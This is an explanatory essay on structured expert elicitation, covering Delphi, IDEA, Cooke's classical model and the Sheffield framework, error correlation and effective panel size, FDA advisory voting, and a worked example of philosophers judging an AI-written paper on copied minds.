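# Structured Expert Elicitation and Independent Judgment: Delphi, IDEA, Cooke's Classical Model, and Panels Judging AI-Written Philosophy

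## What expert elicitation does and what independence means in it

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for drawing judgments from people who know a subject, in a form that others can record, compare and combine. Risk analysts, health economists and engineers use it when someone has to make a decision without the data that would settle the matter. They might need to estimate how far an invasive insect will spread, or how many patients on a new cancer drug will be alive in ten years when the only trial ran for two. Some people can estimate these things better than others, and they can also state how unsure they are, which a decision-maker needs as much as the estimate. The usual product is therefore a probability, or a range of values with a probability attached. The people who answer are the panelists, and whoever runs the procedure and passes feedback to them is the facilitator.

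Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, advise analysts to elicit judgments only where other data are insufficient and more are unlikely to be collected. In practice people use expert opinion more freely than that, and often carelessly. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the British body that appraises new medical treatments. Twenty-three used some form of expert elicitation, but only four appraisals gave details of the method, such as a questionnaire or a transcript.

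Hanea and colleagues call a procedure "structured" only if it consults more than one expert, avoids free round-table discussion, and uses questions whose answers could in principle be checked.

### Why not hold a meeting?

The easy alternative is to put the experts in a room and let them talk. Once the first speaker names a figure, the others tend to adjust too little away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Confident speakers also dominate the discussion, and junior members hesitate to contradict senior ones.

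Hanea and colleagues report that research has found no correlation between experts' credentials, or their peers' recommendations, and the quality of their judgments about uncertain facts. A group that defers to its most eminent member should therefore not expect to gain accuracy by doing so. Deference also prevents an outsider from telling whether twelve people who agree each reached the view themselves or eleven of them deferred to one.

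Suppose that a philosophy journal receives a paper written by an AI system. The paper argues that two exact copies of one mind count morally as one, so if two computers run the same mind through the same painful hour, the world is no worse than if only one had done so. The editor asks twelve philosophers how likely it is that the argument succeeds. This is an awkward case for elicitation because Hanea and colleagues confine themselves to matters of fact and exclude value judgments, and no experiment will ever show whether copies count once or twice. But the editor faces the same practical problem as in any elicitation. If the panel meets and a famous philosopher of mind opens by calling the paper obviously right, the editor learns less from the other eleven opinions, because the first may have influenced them.

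The editor has each of the twelve philosophers work alone to write down a probability and the reasons for it, and locks these sealed first judgments before anyone sees anyone else's. The editor also removes the names. The question is then whether the panel has given twelve independent opinions.

### Three things called independence

The word covers three properties, and the editor has secured two of them.

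Procedural independence means that no panelist had seen another's answer when giving their own. An organiser can guarantee this and show the records to a sceptic.

Anonymity means that panelists do not know who gave which answer. This removes the influence of a famous name, but a philosopher who learns that nine unnamed colleagues accept an argument may still defer to them. Procedural independence does not require anonymity, since people who never confer can sign their answers.

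Having uncorrelated errors is a separate condition, which two panelists meet when knowing that one is wrong on a question doesn't help predict whether the other is wrong in the same direction. Error correlation is the degree to which panelists fall short of this condition, and it depends on who they are and what they are looking at.

Suppose the paper on copies goes from "the two experiences are exactly alike" to "there is only one experience" without an argument. Two coins from the same mint can be exactly alike and still be two coins, so the step needs one. Smooth prose hides the gap, and eight of the twelve philosophers, each working alone, miss it. The editor receives eight sealed approvals that look like separate confirmations, and cannot tell from them that all eight philosophers made the same mistake.

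In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) built a mathematical model of how opinions become correlated among people who need never speak to each other. Each judge weighs a number of cues, such as test results or sales figures, and adds some random error. If two judges give the cues the same weights, the correlation between their opinions is 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the amount of random noise in a judge's opinions relative to the signal. With noise a quarter the size of the signal, the correlation is 0.8. Since only random error makes these two judges differ, low correlation can result from carelessness and isn't valuable for its own sake.

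Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast the number of pages sold each year from the same five pieces of information. The forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations between 0.76 and 0.97 in medicine, economic modelling and sports forecasting. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because competent people's forecasts should rise and fall together as the truth does. Only the part of the agreement that comes from shared error damages a panel.

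Sealing the answers prevents panelists from copying each other, which is one source of that error. It cannot remove the influence of the training and literature they share or, in the editor's case, the AI-written text they have all read.

### How many judges a panel is worth

A little algebra puts a size on the loss. Let each of n judges make errors with variance s², and let the errors of any two judges correlate at r. The variance of the panel's average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

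(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m judges with uncorrelated errors has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

**m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

A panel's effective number of judges is the number of judges with uncorrelated errors whose average would be as precise as the panel's. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this idea for advice from dependent sources in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

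If r = 0.3 for the twelve philosophers, the denominator is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, and 12/4.3 is about 2.8. The twelve opinions give the editor about as much precision as 2.8 independent ones.

Adding more philosophers hardly helps. A hundred of them at the same correlation are equivalent to 3.26 independent ones. The variance of the average is rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not depend on n, so the effective number stays below 1/r, here 3.33, however large the panel. Clemen and Winkler called such bounds "remarkably low".

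Lowering r helps much more than adding judges. Eight judges whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to 3.33 independent judges, which is the limit for even an unlimited crowd at 0.3. An editor with money for more panelists would do better to replace some of the twelve with people likely to make different errors, perhaps a logician who has never worked on personal identity. The arithmetic also agrees with the usual advice on panel size. Hanea and colleagues cite simulations and experiments in which five to twelve experts were enough for a fairly robust equal-weight average, with little gain beyond twelve. At r = 0.3, five judges are equivalent to 2.3 independent judges and twelve to 2.8.

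Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in a large database of elicitations kept at Delft University of Technology. He notes that most methods of combining experts' answers assume the experts are independent, which is unlikely to hold in practice. In the studies where experts' judgments were correlated, methods that allowed for the correlation forecast better.

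The most precise measurements of independence between judges come from panels of AI systems, because researchers can ask them a thousand questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models answered separately, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single model 71.8%.

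Some of Kohli's models are now old, but better models may not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three recent models from different companies on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each model picked the better answer over 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56.

In the same experiment, those three judges had an effective number of only 1.4, yet their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs. A mixed panel of eleven, with an effective number of 3.8, was right on 91.5%. The formula concerns the variance of an average, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. A few very good judges who share their rare mistakes can beat a larger, more varied group. The formula also treats every pair of judges alike, so if a handful of panelists share a blind spot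 and the rest do not, the average correlation can be low even when that blind spot tips close votes the wrong way.

A more serious problem for the editor is that the paper on copies has no answer key, so r cannot be computed and the 0.3 above is an assumption. Kohli could compute r because he scored answers against the majority verdict of a hundred human annotators on each item. If r is 0.1, the twelve philosophers are equivalent to 5.7 independent ones, and if r is 0.6, they are equivalent to 1.6. Their agreement with each other cannot show which value is correct, because panelists can agree just as closely when they are all wrong as when they are all right.

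### Four protocols side by side

The most common procedures all begin with private answers but differ in what happens next. The table draws on the comparisons by Hanea and colleagues and by Soares and colleagues.

| Protocol | What panelists see of each other's answers, and when | How the answers become one |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | After each private round, a summary without names; no discussion | Rounds repeat until agreement is close enough; some versions average the last round |
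| IDEA | After a private first estimate, the panel's estimates without names, then a discussion; each panelist then makes a private second estimate | An average of the second estimates, with equal or performance weights |
| Cooke's classical model | Nothing | A weighted average, with weights from each expert's score on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will learn |
| Sheffield framework | After a private first estimate, the individual estimates, then a face-to-face discussion | The group settles on a single probability distribution |

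Cooke's model is the only one of the four whose final answer rests entirely on procedurally independent judgments. In the others, organisers accept some influence between panelists so that panelists can share evidence and reasons. Hanea and colleagues say that there is little evidence on whether this trade-off is worthwhile, and that they know of no well-powered experiment comparing the protocols.

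The Sheffield framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, gives discussion the largest role. O'Hagan's *SHELF* dates the first version to 2008. An experienced facilitator first elicits a probability distribution for the unknown quantity from each expert alone, asking for the upper and lower bounds first so that a central guess does not become an anchor. The experts then meet, usually in person. The facilitator asks about the differences between their answers and tries to bring the group to one distribution that all can accept. If they cannot agree on their own, the experts consider how a rational impartial observer would characterise the group's views. This allows an expert who disagrees to accept the joint distribution while keeping a different private view.

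Soares and colleagues describe an elicitation in which clinical experts estimated the long-term survival of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, after a new cell therapy. A web application showed their estimates beside the survival curve from a shorter study. Each expert answered alone, saw the others' estimates without names, and then joined a meeting that produced the consensus estimate.

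Pressure to agree can leave the final distribution narrower than the experts' real uncertainty, and Soares and colleagues think the impartial-observer question guards against this only if the facilitator is experienced. SHELF's developers, by contrast, write on its website that an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to run a competent elicitation. Results are scarce. Hanea and colleagues cite one study, with three experts, in which the group's distribution performed better than the three initial ones, but they call it very preliminary.

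Discussion of this kind, unlike sealed envelopes, would let the four philosophers who noticed the jump from "exactly alike" to "only one" point it out to the eight who missed it. If all twelve had missed it, nobody in the meeting could have corrected the error.

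## Recording individual judgments before discussion

All four protocols start with sealed first judgments, but this step protects very little if the organiser asks a vague question, collects a number without the reasons behind it, or keeps the answers in a spreadsheet that anyone can edit.

### What to record

Panelists' answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. Rowe (2001) advises organisers to phrase questions in a balanced way, with short definitions and without emotive terms or irrelevant information, and to check whether each panelist's answers are consistent with each other. The editor asked how likely the argument about copied minds is to succeed, so the form has to define "succeeds". Suppose an argument succeeds if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. A philosopher is then inconsistent if they give the argument a 70% chance of succeeding but its conclusion,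 that copies count as one, only a 60% chance of being true, because any argument that succeeds in this sense has a true conclusion.

The form should have a separate line for confidence, because two philosophers may both write 50%, one after twenty years of work on personal identity and the other after skimming the paper.

Panelists should also record their reasons on the form, because discussion changes the reasons people give. Four of the twelve philosophers noticed that the paper jumps from "exactly alike" to "only one". Reasons written before the meeting show the editor that four people found this gap independently. If reasons are collected only afterward, all twelve may mention the gap, and nobody can tell who noticed it unaided.

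Finally, panelists should report any prior exposure to the question, such as having refereed the paper, argued about it with another panelist, or asked an AI system for an opinion of it. If two panelists discussed the paper at a conference last month, they may no longer be procedurally independent, and the facilitator has no other way to find out.

The organiser should lock each panelist's answer, given after reading the material, and show it to no other panelist until the last answer has arrived. Ideally the facilitator should also wait to read the answers, because seeing eleven approvals might bias the reminder they send to the twelfth philosopher.

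### Fixing the questions and the combination rule

An organiser who reads the answers before deciding how to combine them can pick the rule that gives the result they prefer. Pre-registration prevents this by having the organiser publish the questions and the combination rule, with a date, before anyone answers.

Suppose the eight philosophers who missed the gap each write 0.8 and the four who saw it each write 0.1. The average is 0.57 and the median is 0.8. An editor who accepts papers that score above 0.6 would reject this one using the average but accept it using the median.

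The difference can be much larger when panelists estimate quantities. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, including the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometre. The ordinary average of the students' first guesses was 2,644, because a few guesses were enormous. Their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so reduces the influence of huge ones, was 132. Over all the questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than individual first guesses in only 21.3% of cases, compared with 77.1% for the average on the logarithmic scale.

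Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which is sensible for numbers of this kind. They could confirm the choice because they knew the true answers, and they acknowledge that the many possible averages leave "ample room for adjustments". The editor has no true answer to check a rule against, so fixing one beforehand is even more important.

An organiser who wants the option of discarding "unserious" answers should write down in advance what would count as unserious. Lorenz and colleagues removed ten values from their data. Five came from one student who had apparently confused metres with kilometres, and four were jokes by students who typed in absurd numbers to see how they would affect the group's figures. These removals seem reasonable, but in a panel of twelve philosophers, dropping one answer could change the result.

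### Proving that nobody changed an answer

The simplest way to prove that judgments were recorded before discussion is to have someone outside the panel time-stamp them. Each philosopher uploads the completed form to a repository that records when it arrived and does not allow edits. Everyone has to trust the repository's operators, who may also be able to read the answers.

Philosophers can use hashes to commit to their answers before showing them to anyone. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash, which is 64 characters long for SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same hash. Each philosopher writes an answer and reasons in a file, computes its hash, and posts the hash where everyone can see it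 but nobody can alter it. Once all twelve hashes are posted, the philosophers release their files, and anyone can recompute the hashes to check that the files haven't changed.

A colleague can work out a short answer from its hash. If the file contains only "0.80", they can compute the hashes of all 101 probabilities from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the philosopher adds a long random string to the file and keeps the string secret until the release. With 128 random bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings, far too many to try.

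A panelist could also cheat by posting two hashes, one for a file containing 0.2 and one for a file containing 0.8, and later releasing whichever looks better. The organiser should therefore accept one hash per person and publish the list of names and hashes. A panelist might also refuse to release the file, so the organiser should pre-register how to treat a missing answer.

An ordinary web form with a reliable log is probably enough for a journal whose panelists trust the editor. Hashes are more useful when the organiser has a stake in the result, such as when the company that built the AI system that wrote the paper also runs the panel. Neither method shows that a philosopher worked alone. A hash proves only that the text has not changed since the philosopher posted the hash.

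### Does answering separately make the result more accurate?

The experiments on this question disagree, and the disagreement is instructive.

In estimate-talk-estimate, people write down private estimates, discuss them, and then write new ones. Gustafson and others tested it in 1973 against written feedback without discussion. According to Becker's 2018 doctoral thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, discussion made the estimates significantly more accurate than independent ones, but written feedback did not. Since later studies found that written feedback does help, Becker suggests that the 1973 experiment may have been too small to detect the benefit.

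Graefe and Armstrong (2011) compared four ways of answering ten factual questions, using 227 people and eleven groups for each method. They found no significant overall difference in accuracy between ordinary meetings, groups that write before they talk, Delphi, and prediction markets, in which people bet on the answers. But they deliberately chose questions on which no member was likely to know something the others did not, so the groups had little to gain from talking. The philosophers' case is different because four of them know about a gap that eight have missed.

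Lorenz and colleagues allowed no discussion in their experiment. Students sat in separate cubicles, twelve to a session, and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw either nothing, the average of the group's previous estimates, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. They earned money for accurate estimates, but not for agreeing with each other.

The students who saw others' estimates moved towards each other, but the error of the group's combined estimate barely changed. An identity explains how both can happen. If we measure errors as squared distances, then

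**error of the average = average error of the individuals − spread of the individuals around their average**

Suppose the true value is 6 and four people guess 4, 8, 12 and 16. The average is 10, so its squared error is 16. The individuals' squared errors average 36, and their spread (the variance) is 20. Now everyone moves halfway towards the average, to 7, 9, 11 and 13. The individuals' squared errors now average 21 and the spread is 5. Three of the four guesses are closer to the true value, but the average is still 10 and its squared error is still 16, so someone who relies on the average has gained nothing.

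That person may even be worse off, because the first four guesses ran from 4 to 16, which includes the truth, and the revised ones run from 7 to 13, which excludes it. Lorenz and colleagues found the same tendency in their data. They scored each group of twelve from 6, when the truth lay between the two middle estimates, to 0, when it lay outside all of them. Groups whose members saw each other's estimates scored about one point lower than groups whose members did not. Their members also became more confident than members of the other groups, although the groups were no more accurate.

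A footnote in the same paper reports that the students' first estimates, made before they saw anyone else's, seemed to vary more in the condition where no other student would see them. The difference came mainly from the questions about crime. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students who expected others to see their estimates may have been more cautious, to avoid standing out. If they are right, a panelist can feel pressure to conform even while filling in a sealed form, because the facilitator has promised to circulate the answers later.

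Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion about influence. In an online experiment, people made estimates alone, then some could see other people's answers and revise their own. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. When one person had far more connections than the rest, the group tended to follow that person, and its average was as likely to get worse as to get better.

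Equal connections help because people do not respond equally to what they see. A reanalysis of the Lorenz data, which Becker describes in his thesis, found that students whose first estimates were closer to the truth changed them less. In the earlier example of four guesses, the true value is 6. If the people at 4 and 8 keep their guesses and the people at 12 and 16 move halfway to the average, the guesses become 4, 8, 11 and 13, and the average falls from 10 to 9.

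On this account the groups in Zurich should have improved too, since no student had more connections than another. Their collective error fell slightly, especially when they saw only the average. Lorenz and colleagues considered this a coincidence, because most students had guessed too low and the ordinary average they were shown was too high, so seeing it pulled their guesses in the right direction. With 24 group results per condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

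Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer another explanation for the conflict. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that spreading influence evenly gives the smaller error when the first estimates cluster symmetrically. When a few of those estimates are far too high, groups do better if some members have more influence than others.

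If nine people guess 10 and one guesses 1,000 when the truth is 12, the average is 109. Suppose one talkative person's guess then makes up a third of the group's answer, and the average makes up the rest. If that person guessed 10, the answer falls to 76, which is still far off but much closer to the truth. There is a nine in ten chance that the talkative person guessed 10.

An organiser can get better protection than this without a dominant speaker by taking the median of the ten guesses, which is 10. The finding also doesn't help the editor much, because Almaatouq and colleagues studied only numerical estimates with an objective true value. They found concentrated influence useful when a few guesses are wildly too high, but a philosopher's probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far too high it can be.

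People who stand firm on numerical estimates tend to be closer to the truth. On yes-or-no questions, however, Becker writes that confidence seems to go with accuracy only when the majority is already right, so discussion may entrench a mistaken majority. He had found no experiment that tested this directly. But the risk would apply to a panel that is wrong by eight votes to four, which is a reason for the editor to ask for probabilities and reasons instead of "accept" or "reject".

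### When drug advisers stopped voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes committees of outside experts to advise on difficult decisions about drugs and medical devices. The experts usually meet for a day, discuss the evidence, and vote on questions such as whether a product is safe. Before August 2007, members voted aloud in turn, explaining their votes as they went. Since then they have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing electronic buttons, and have revealed and explained their individual votes only after the tally. The votes are still public, as Urfalino and Costa (2010) stress in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, and are hidden only while members are voting.

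The agency wanted to stop later voters from following earlier ones, which economists call herding. Newham and Midjord, in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change of procedure to estimate how common herding had been. They concluded that around half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Herding must have changed a smaller share of votes, since a willing panelist switches only when earlier votes conflict with their own view.

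*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 1,091 votes at 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous under the old procedure and 26% under the new one. After adjusting for differences in the products, questions and committee members, the researchers estimated that the unanimous share fell from 44.5% to 32.1%.

The researchers attribute just over half of the fall to a change in the discussions before the votes, rather than to less herding. They used software to place the words of each transcript in a mathematical space where words with similar meanings lie close together, and measured how widely the words spread. By this measure, the discussions covered a wider range of topics after 2007. Members also put a larger share of their questions to named colleagues (9.9%, up from 8.0%) and divided the speaking time more evenly. The researchers' explanation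 is that members who vote simultaneously have to find out what the others know during the discussion, because they can no longer sit back and learn it from earlier votes.

The committees' advice may have improved as well. The FDA later added a boxed warning, its most serious safety label, to 14 of 43 drugs that it had approved without one on a committee's recommendation under the old procedure, and to 6 of 68 under the new procedure. Withdrawals from the market fell from 6 of 70 drugs to 5 of 145. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

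However, problems with drugs from the later years had less time to emerge, and when the researchers allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant. All the committees switched to simultaneous voting on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules during the same period. The case for simultaneous voting is good but not conclusive.

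Having panel members vote simultaneously does not remove the influence of the discussion before the vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines split votes at one FDA device panel's meetings from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously. If later voters were simply following earlier ones, they would be more likely to join the majority. Perhaps early speakers persuade some of those who speak after them, an opportunity that late speakers lack.

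Discussion is still worth keeping. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimate that deliberation significantly increases the accuracy of FDA committees. But committee members cast their sealed votes only after discussion, so nobody can tell from the votes what each member thought beforehand. The editor's procedure records those earlier judgments.

### Who moved, and towards whom

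With a private answer from before the discussion and another from after it, an organiser can calculate how far each panelist moved towards the rest:

**shift = (second answer − first answer) / (average of the others' first answers − first answer)**

A shift of 0 means that the panelist kept their first answer, and a shift of 1 means that they adopted the others' average. One of the four philosophers who saw the gap wrote 0.1, while the other eleven panelists averaged 0.61. If that philosopher writes 0.4 after the meeting, the shift is 0.3/0.51, or about 0.59. The editor can then compare the reasons given before and after the meeting. A philosopher who now explains why "exactly alike" does imply "only one" has probably learned something, whereas one who gives no new reason has probably given in to the group. IDEA routinely collects answers before and after discussion, and some grant panels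 do the same with reviewers' scores.

It is harder to find out which colleague moved someone. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, model conversations between three people as a network in which each person gives a weight to each of the others. The editor could likewise treat each philosopher's second answer as a weighted average of all twelve first answers. The twelve weights add up to 1, so eleven are unknown for each philosopher. Each question supplies one equation, so the editor would need at least eleven questions to work out the weights, and more to allow for noise. With a single paper to judge, the written reasons are a better guide. If seven philosophers repeat a point that appeared on only one of the sealed forms, its source is fairly clear.

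None of these measurements can detect an influence that acted before the first answer. The question about prior exposure helps a little, because the editor can check whether most approvals came from people who had read the same favourable review. But panelists can report only the influences they know about. If the eight philosophers who approved the paper all learned as students to treat identical experiences as a single experience, their hashes will all match, and they will not think to mention this training on the form.

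## The Delphi method: anonymous rounds with controlled feedback

In the Delphi method, each panelist first answers in private. The facilitator then summarizes the answers without naming anyone, and each panelist reads this controlled feedback and answers again in private. The facilitator can repeat the cycle several times. The panelists never meet, and they influence one another only through the summaries.

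Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote that they wanted "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. Their first panel estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount, as Skulmoski, Hartman and Krahn (2007) report. Its seven members were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel's first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and after further questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360.

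The highest answer was a hundred times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest at the end. Nobody learned the right number, so we cannot tell from the study whether the experts' answers became more accurate or only closer together. To find out, researchers had to go back to questions with known answers.

The method spread anyway. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) guessed that well over a hundred studies were finished, running or planned. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) report in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* that medicine has been the biggest user of Delphi since the 1980s. Philosophers have tried it too, on a panel about critical thinking that reported in 1990.

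### From the first questionnaire to the final median

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright) describes the classical version, in which the first questionnaire asks panelists only to list the issues they think matter. The facilitator merges the lists into questions with numerical answers, which panelists answer in round two. The facilitator then sends everyone the median answer to each question and the two quartiles, which bound the middle half of the answers. In round three, panelists reconsider their answers. The facilitator may ask anyone outside the quartiles for reasons, which the others then read without names. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which people outside the quartiles either defend their answers or re-evaluate them.

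The facilitator ends the rounds when the answers stop changing much. The group's answer is the mean or median of the last round, and every panelist's answer gets equal weight.

Most organisers now skip the open first round and start with fixed questions. The editor with the paper on copied minds would do the same, since the question is already chosen. Eight of the twelve philosophers answer 0.8, and the four who noticed the gap in the argument answer 0.1. The editor calculates a median of 0.8, a lower quartile of 0.1 and an upper quartile of 0.8.

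Under the classical rule, a dissenting view can go unexplained because too many people hold it. The four sceptics sit exactly on the lower quartile, so none of them is outside it. The editor therefore doesn't ask them for reasons, and the other eight never hear about the gap. If only three philosophers had noticed the gap, the lower quartile would have been above 0.1 and the editor would have asked all three for reasons.

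Organisers also differ over when to stop. Khodyakov and colleagues say a Delphi can end when the answers are stable, when the panel reaches consensus, or after a planned number of rounds. Answers can become stable while the panel still disagrees, and a facilitator who waits for consensus then keeps asking until the dissenters give way or lose patience. Rowe and Wright think it is a mistake to add rounds to force agreement when panelists have good reasons for their different answers.

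The few experiments on the number of rounds give no strong reason to run many. In one, the estimates improved up to the fourth round and then levelled off. In another, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. Rowe and Wright suggest three rounds of structured questions, partly because people drop out of long studies.

### Numbers or reasons

Suppose the editor sends out only the median and the quartiles. The four sceptics learn that most of their colleagues gave 0.8 and move halfway there, to 0.45. The panel's average rises from 0.57 to 0.68, so the paper passes the editor's threshold of 0.6 even though nobody has supplied the missing argument. If the editor sends out the reasons instead, the other eight philosophers read that "exactly alike" does not imply "only one" and can check the step for themselves.

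Rowe and Wright tested this difference in 1996. Some of their panelists answered again with no feedback, some saw means and medians, and some saw other people's reasons without averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Those panelists changed their forecasts less often than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. Panelists in the other two groups made bigger changes, but these did not tend to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright conclude that people change their opinions more often to fit in with a group than because of new information, but that new information improves their opinions.

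In earlier experiments at RAND, however, sharing panelists' reasons did not make the answers more accurate. Dalkey asked panelists whose second answers fell outside the first-round quartiles to write down their reasons, and showed the whole group a summary. A control group saw only the numbers.

I think the subject matter explains much of the conflict. Dalkey's panelists were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the questions came from almanacs. The students probably had no reasons worth circulating for their answers to questions like how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965.

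Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, found that accuracy rose significantly when the feedback included a relevant fact along with the median and quartiles. Accuracy did not improve when they replaced the median and quartiles with each panelist's percentile in the group. Feedback seems to help when it contains something panelists did not already know, as the four philosophers' objection does.

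Rowe and Wright advise facilitators to send the average together with reasons from every panelist, including those near the middle, because people can reach the same number by different routes. This would also solve the editor's problem with the sceptics on the quartile. But the advice goes a little beyond the evidence. Their best results came from panelists who saw no averages, and the other experiment they cite compared averages plus reasons with averages alone. Neither tested whether an average adds anything once people have the reasons. The editor could reasonably leave the average out, since it puts pressure on the sceptics but gives them no information about the argument.

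### Twelve studies to two

The usual evidence for Delphi is a count of experiments from Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. The review compared Delphi with "statistical groups", in which people answer separately and the researcher averages their answers. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with groups that meet and talk, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two.

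The twelve wins are less solid than they sound. In their later chapter, Rowe and Wright go through the sixteen comparisons with statistical groups:

| Result for Delphi | Studies |
|---|---|
| Significantly more accurate | 5, of which 2 may report the same data |
| More accurate more often than not, or by a margin that was not significant | 5 |
| More accurate only under some conditions | 2 |
| No substantial difference | 2 |
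| Less accurate | 2 |

Delphi clearly did better in only four or five of the twelve studies, and one of those is Rowe and Wright's own experiment. In one of the two studies that went against Delphi, the panels did worse than their own first-round averages on seven of eight questions.

Many of the comparisons set a panel's last round against its first. An advantage is that the same people produce both answers, but any change may come from the feedback or from having had time to think again. Separating the two effects requires a control group that answers repeatedly without seeing any feedback. Two studies from the 1980s that included such a group suggest that feedback is either unnecessary or harmful. One of them gave panelists some written arguments, but on a task where perhaps no feedback would have helped. In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, which also had a control group, the panelists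 who saw reasons improved more than the control group did.

Most of the experiments also tested a simpler procedure than organisers use in practice. The panelists were often students answering almanac questions, the first round was already structured, and the feedback was a median. According to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, there are few validation studies and many omit relevant details of how they were run. Studies with these weaknesses could miss a real benefit just as easily as they could find a false one. In one study that Rowe and Wright describe, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on questions from outside them.

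The evidence that Delphi beats meetings is a little stronger. Dalkey divided ten graduate students into two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on thirteen of the twenty questions, a difference that could be chance. He also cites a study by Campbell, in which students forecast sixteen economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on thirteen, and groups free to work however they liked were more accurate on two. But the 1999 review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. An editor should therefore prefer Delphi to an unstructured meeting, but has much less reason to prefer it to a well-run alternative.

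### What makes a panelist change

Rowe and Wright (1996) argue that researchers learn little from contests between techniques that applies to other cases, and should instead ask what makes individuals revise their judgments. The cause might be personal, such as expertise or confidence, or procedural, such as the kind of feedback.

Dalkey examined this in his students' answers, comparing how much each panelist changed a first answer with how far that answer was from the group's median and from the truth. Both distances mattered, and he described them as a pull of the median and a pull of the true answer. The pull of the median was much stronger. Far more panelists than he expected moved directly to the nearest quartile, which was one of the numbers printed on their feedback.

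This suggests that the panelists were responding largely to the figures on the page. If a facilitator had reported the wrong median, the panel would probably have drifted towards that figure too. The students in Zurich likewise moved towards an average that a few wild guesses had inflated.

Dalkey's groups still improved slightly overall. Between the first and second rounds, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51, and was unchanged on 80. The main reason was that people who kept their first answers tended to have better ones, so when the others moved towards the group's average, that average moved closer to the truth. The reanalysis of the Zurich data found the same pattern. When the first median was already close to the truth, however, feedback on average made it worse.

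Delphi therefore depends on the more knowledgeable panelists keeping their estimates between rounds. But panelists may also keep their estimates out of mere confidence, and the studies that Rowe and Wright collected disagree about whether confidence is a sign of knowledge. Two found some validity in panelists' ratings of their own expertise, and four found none. In one of the four, researchers got better estimates by averaging only the answers of people whom an outside measure had identified as experts, but not by averaging only those of the most confident people.

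Anonymity doesn't remove these problems. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed social psychology research and concluded that some pressure towards consensus survives in Delphi. For example, panelists may read confidence as a sign of status, even when it is a poor guide to expertise. A philosopher who writes "this is obviously a non sequitur" on an anonymous form may persuade more panelists than one who carefully explains why it is.

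### Half the spread and the same error

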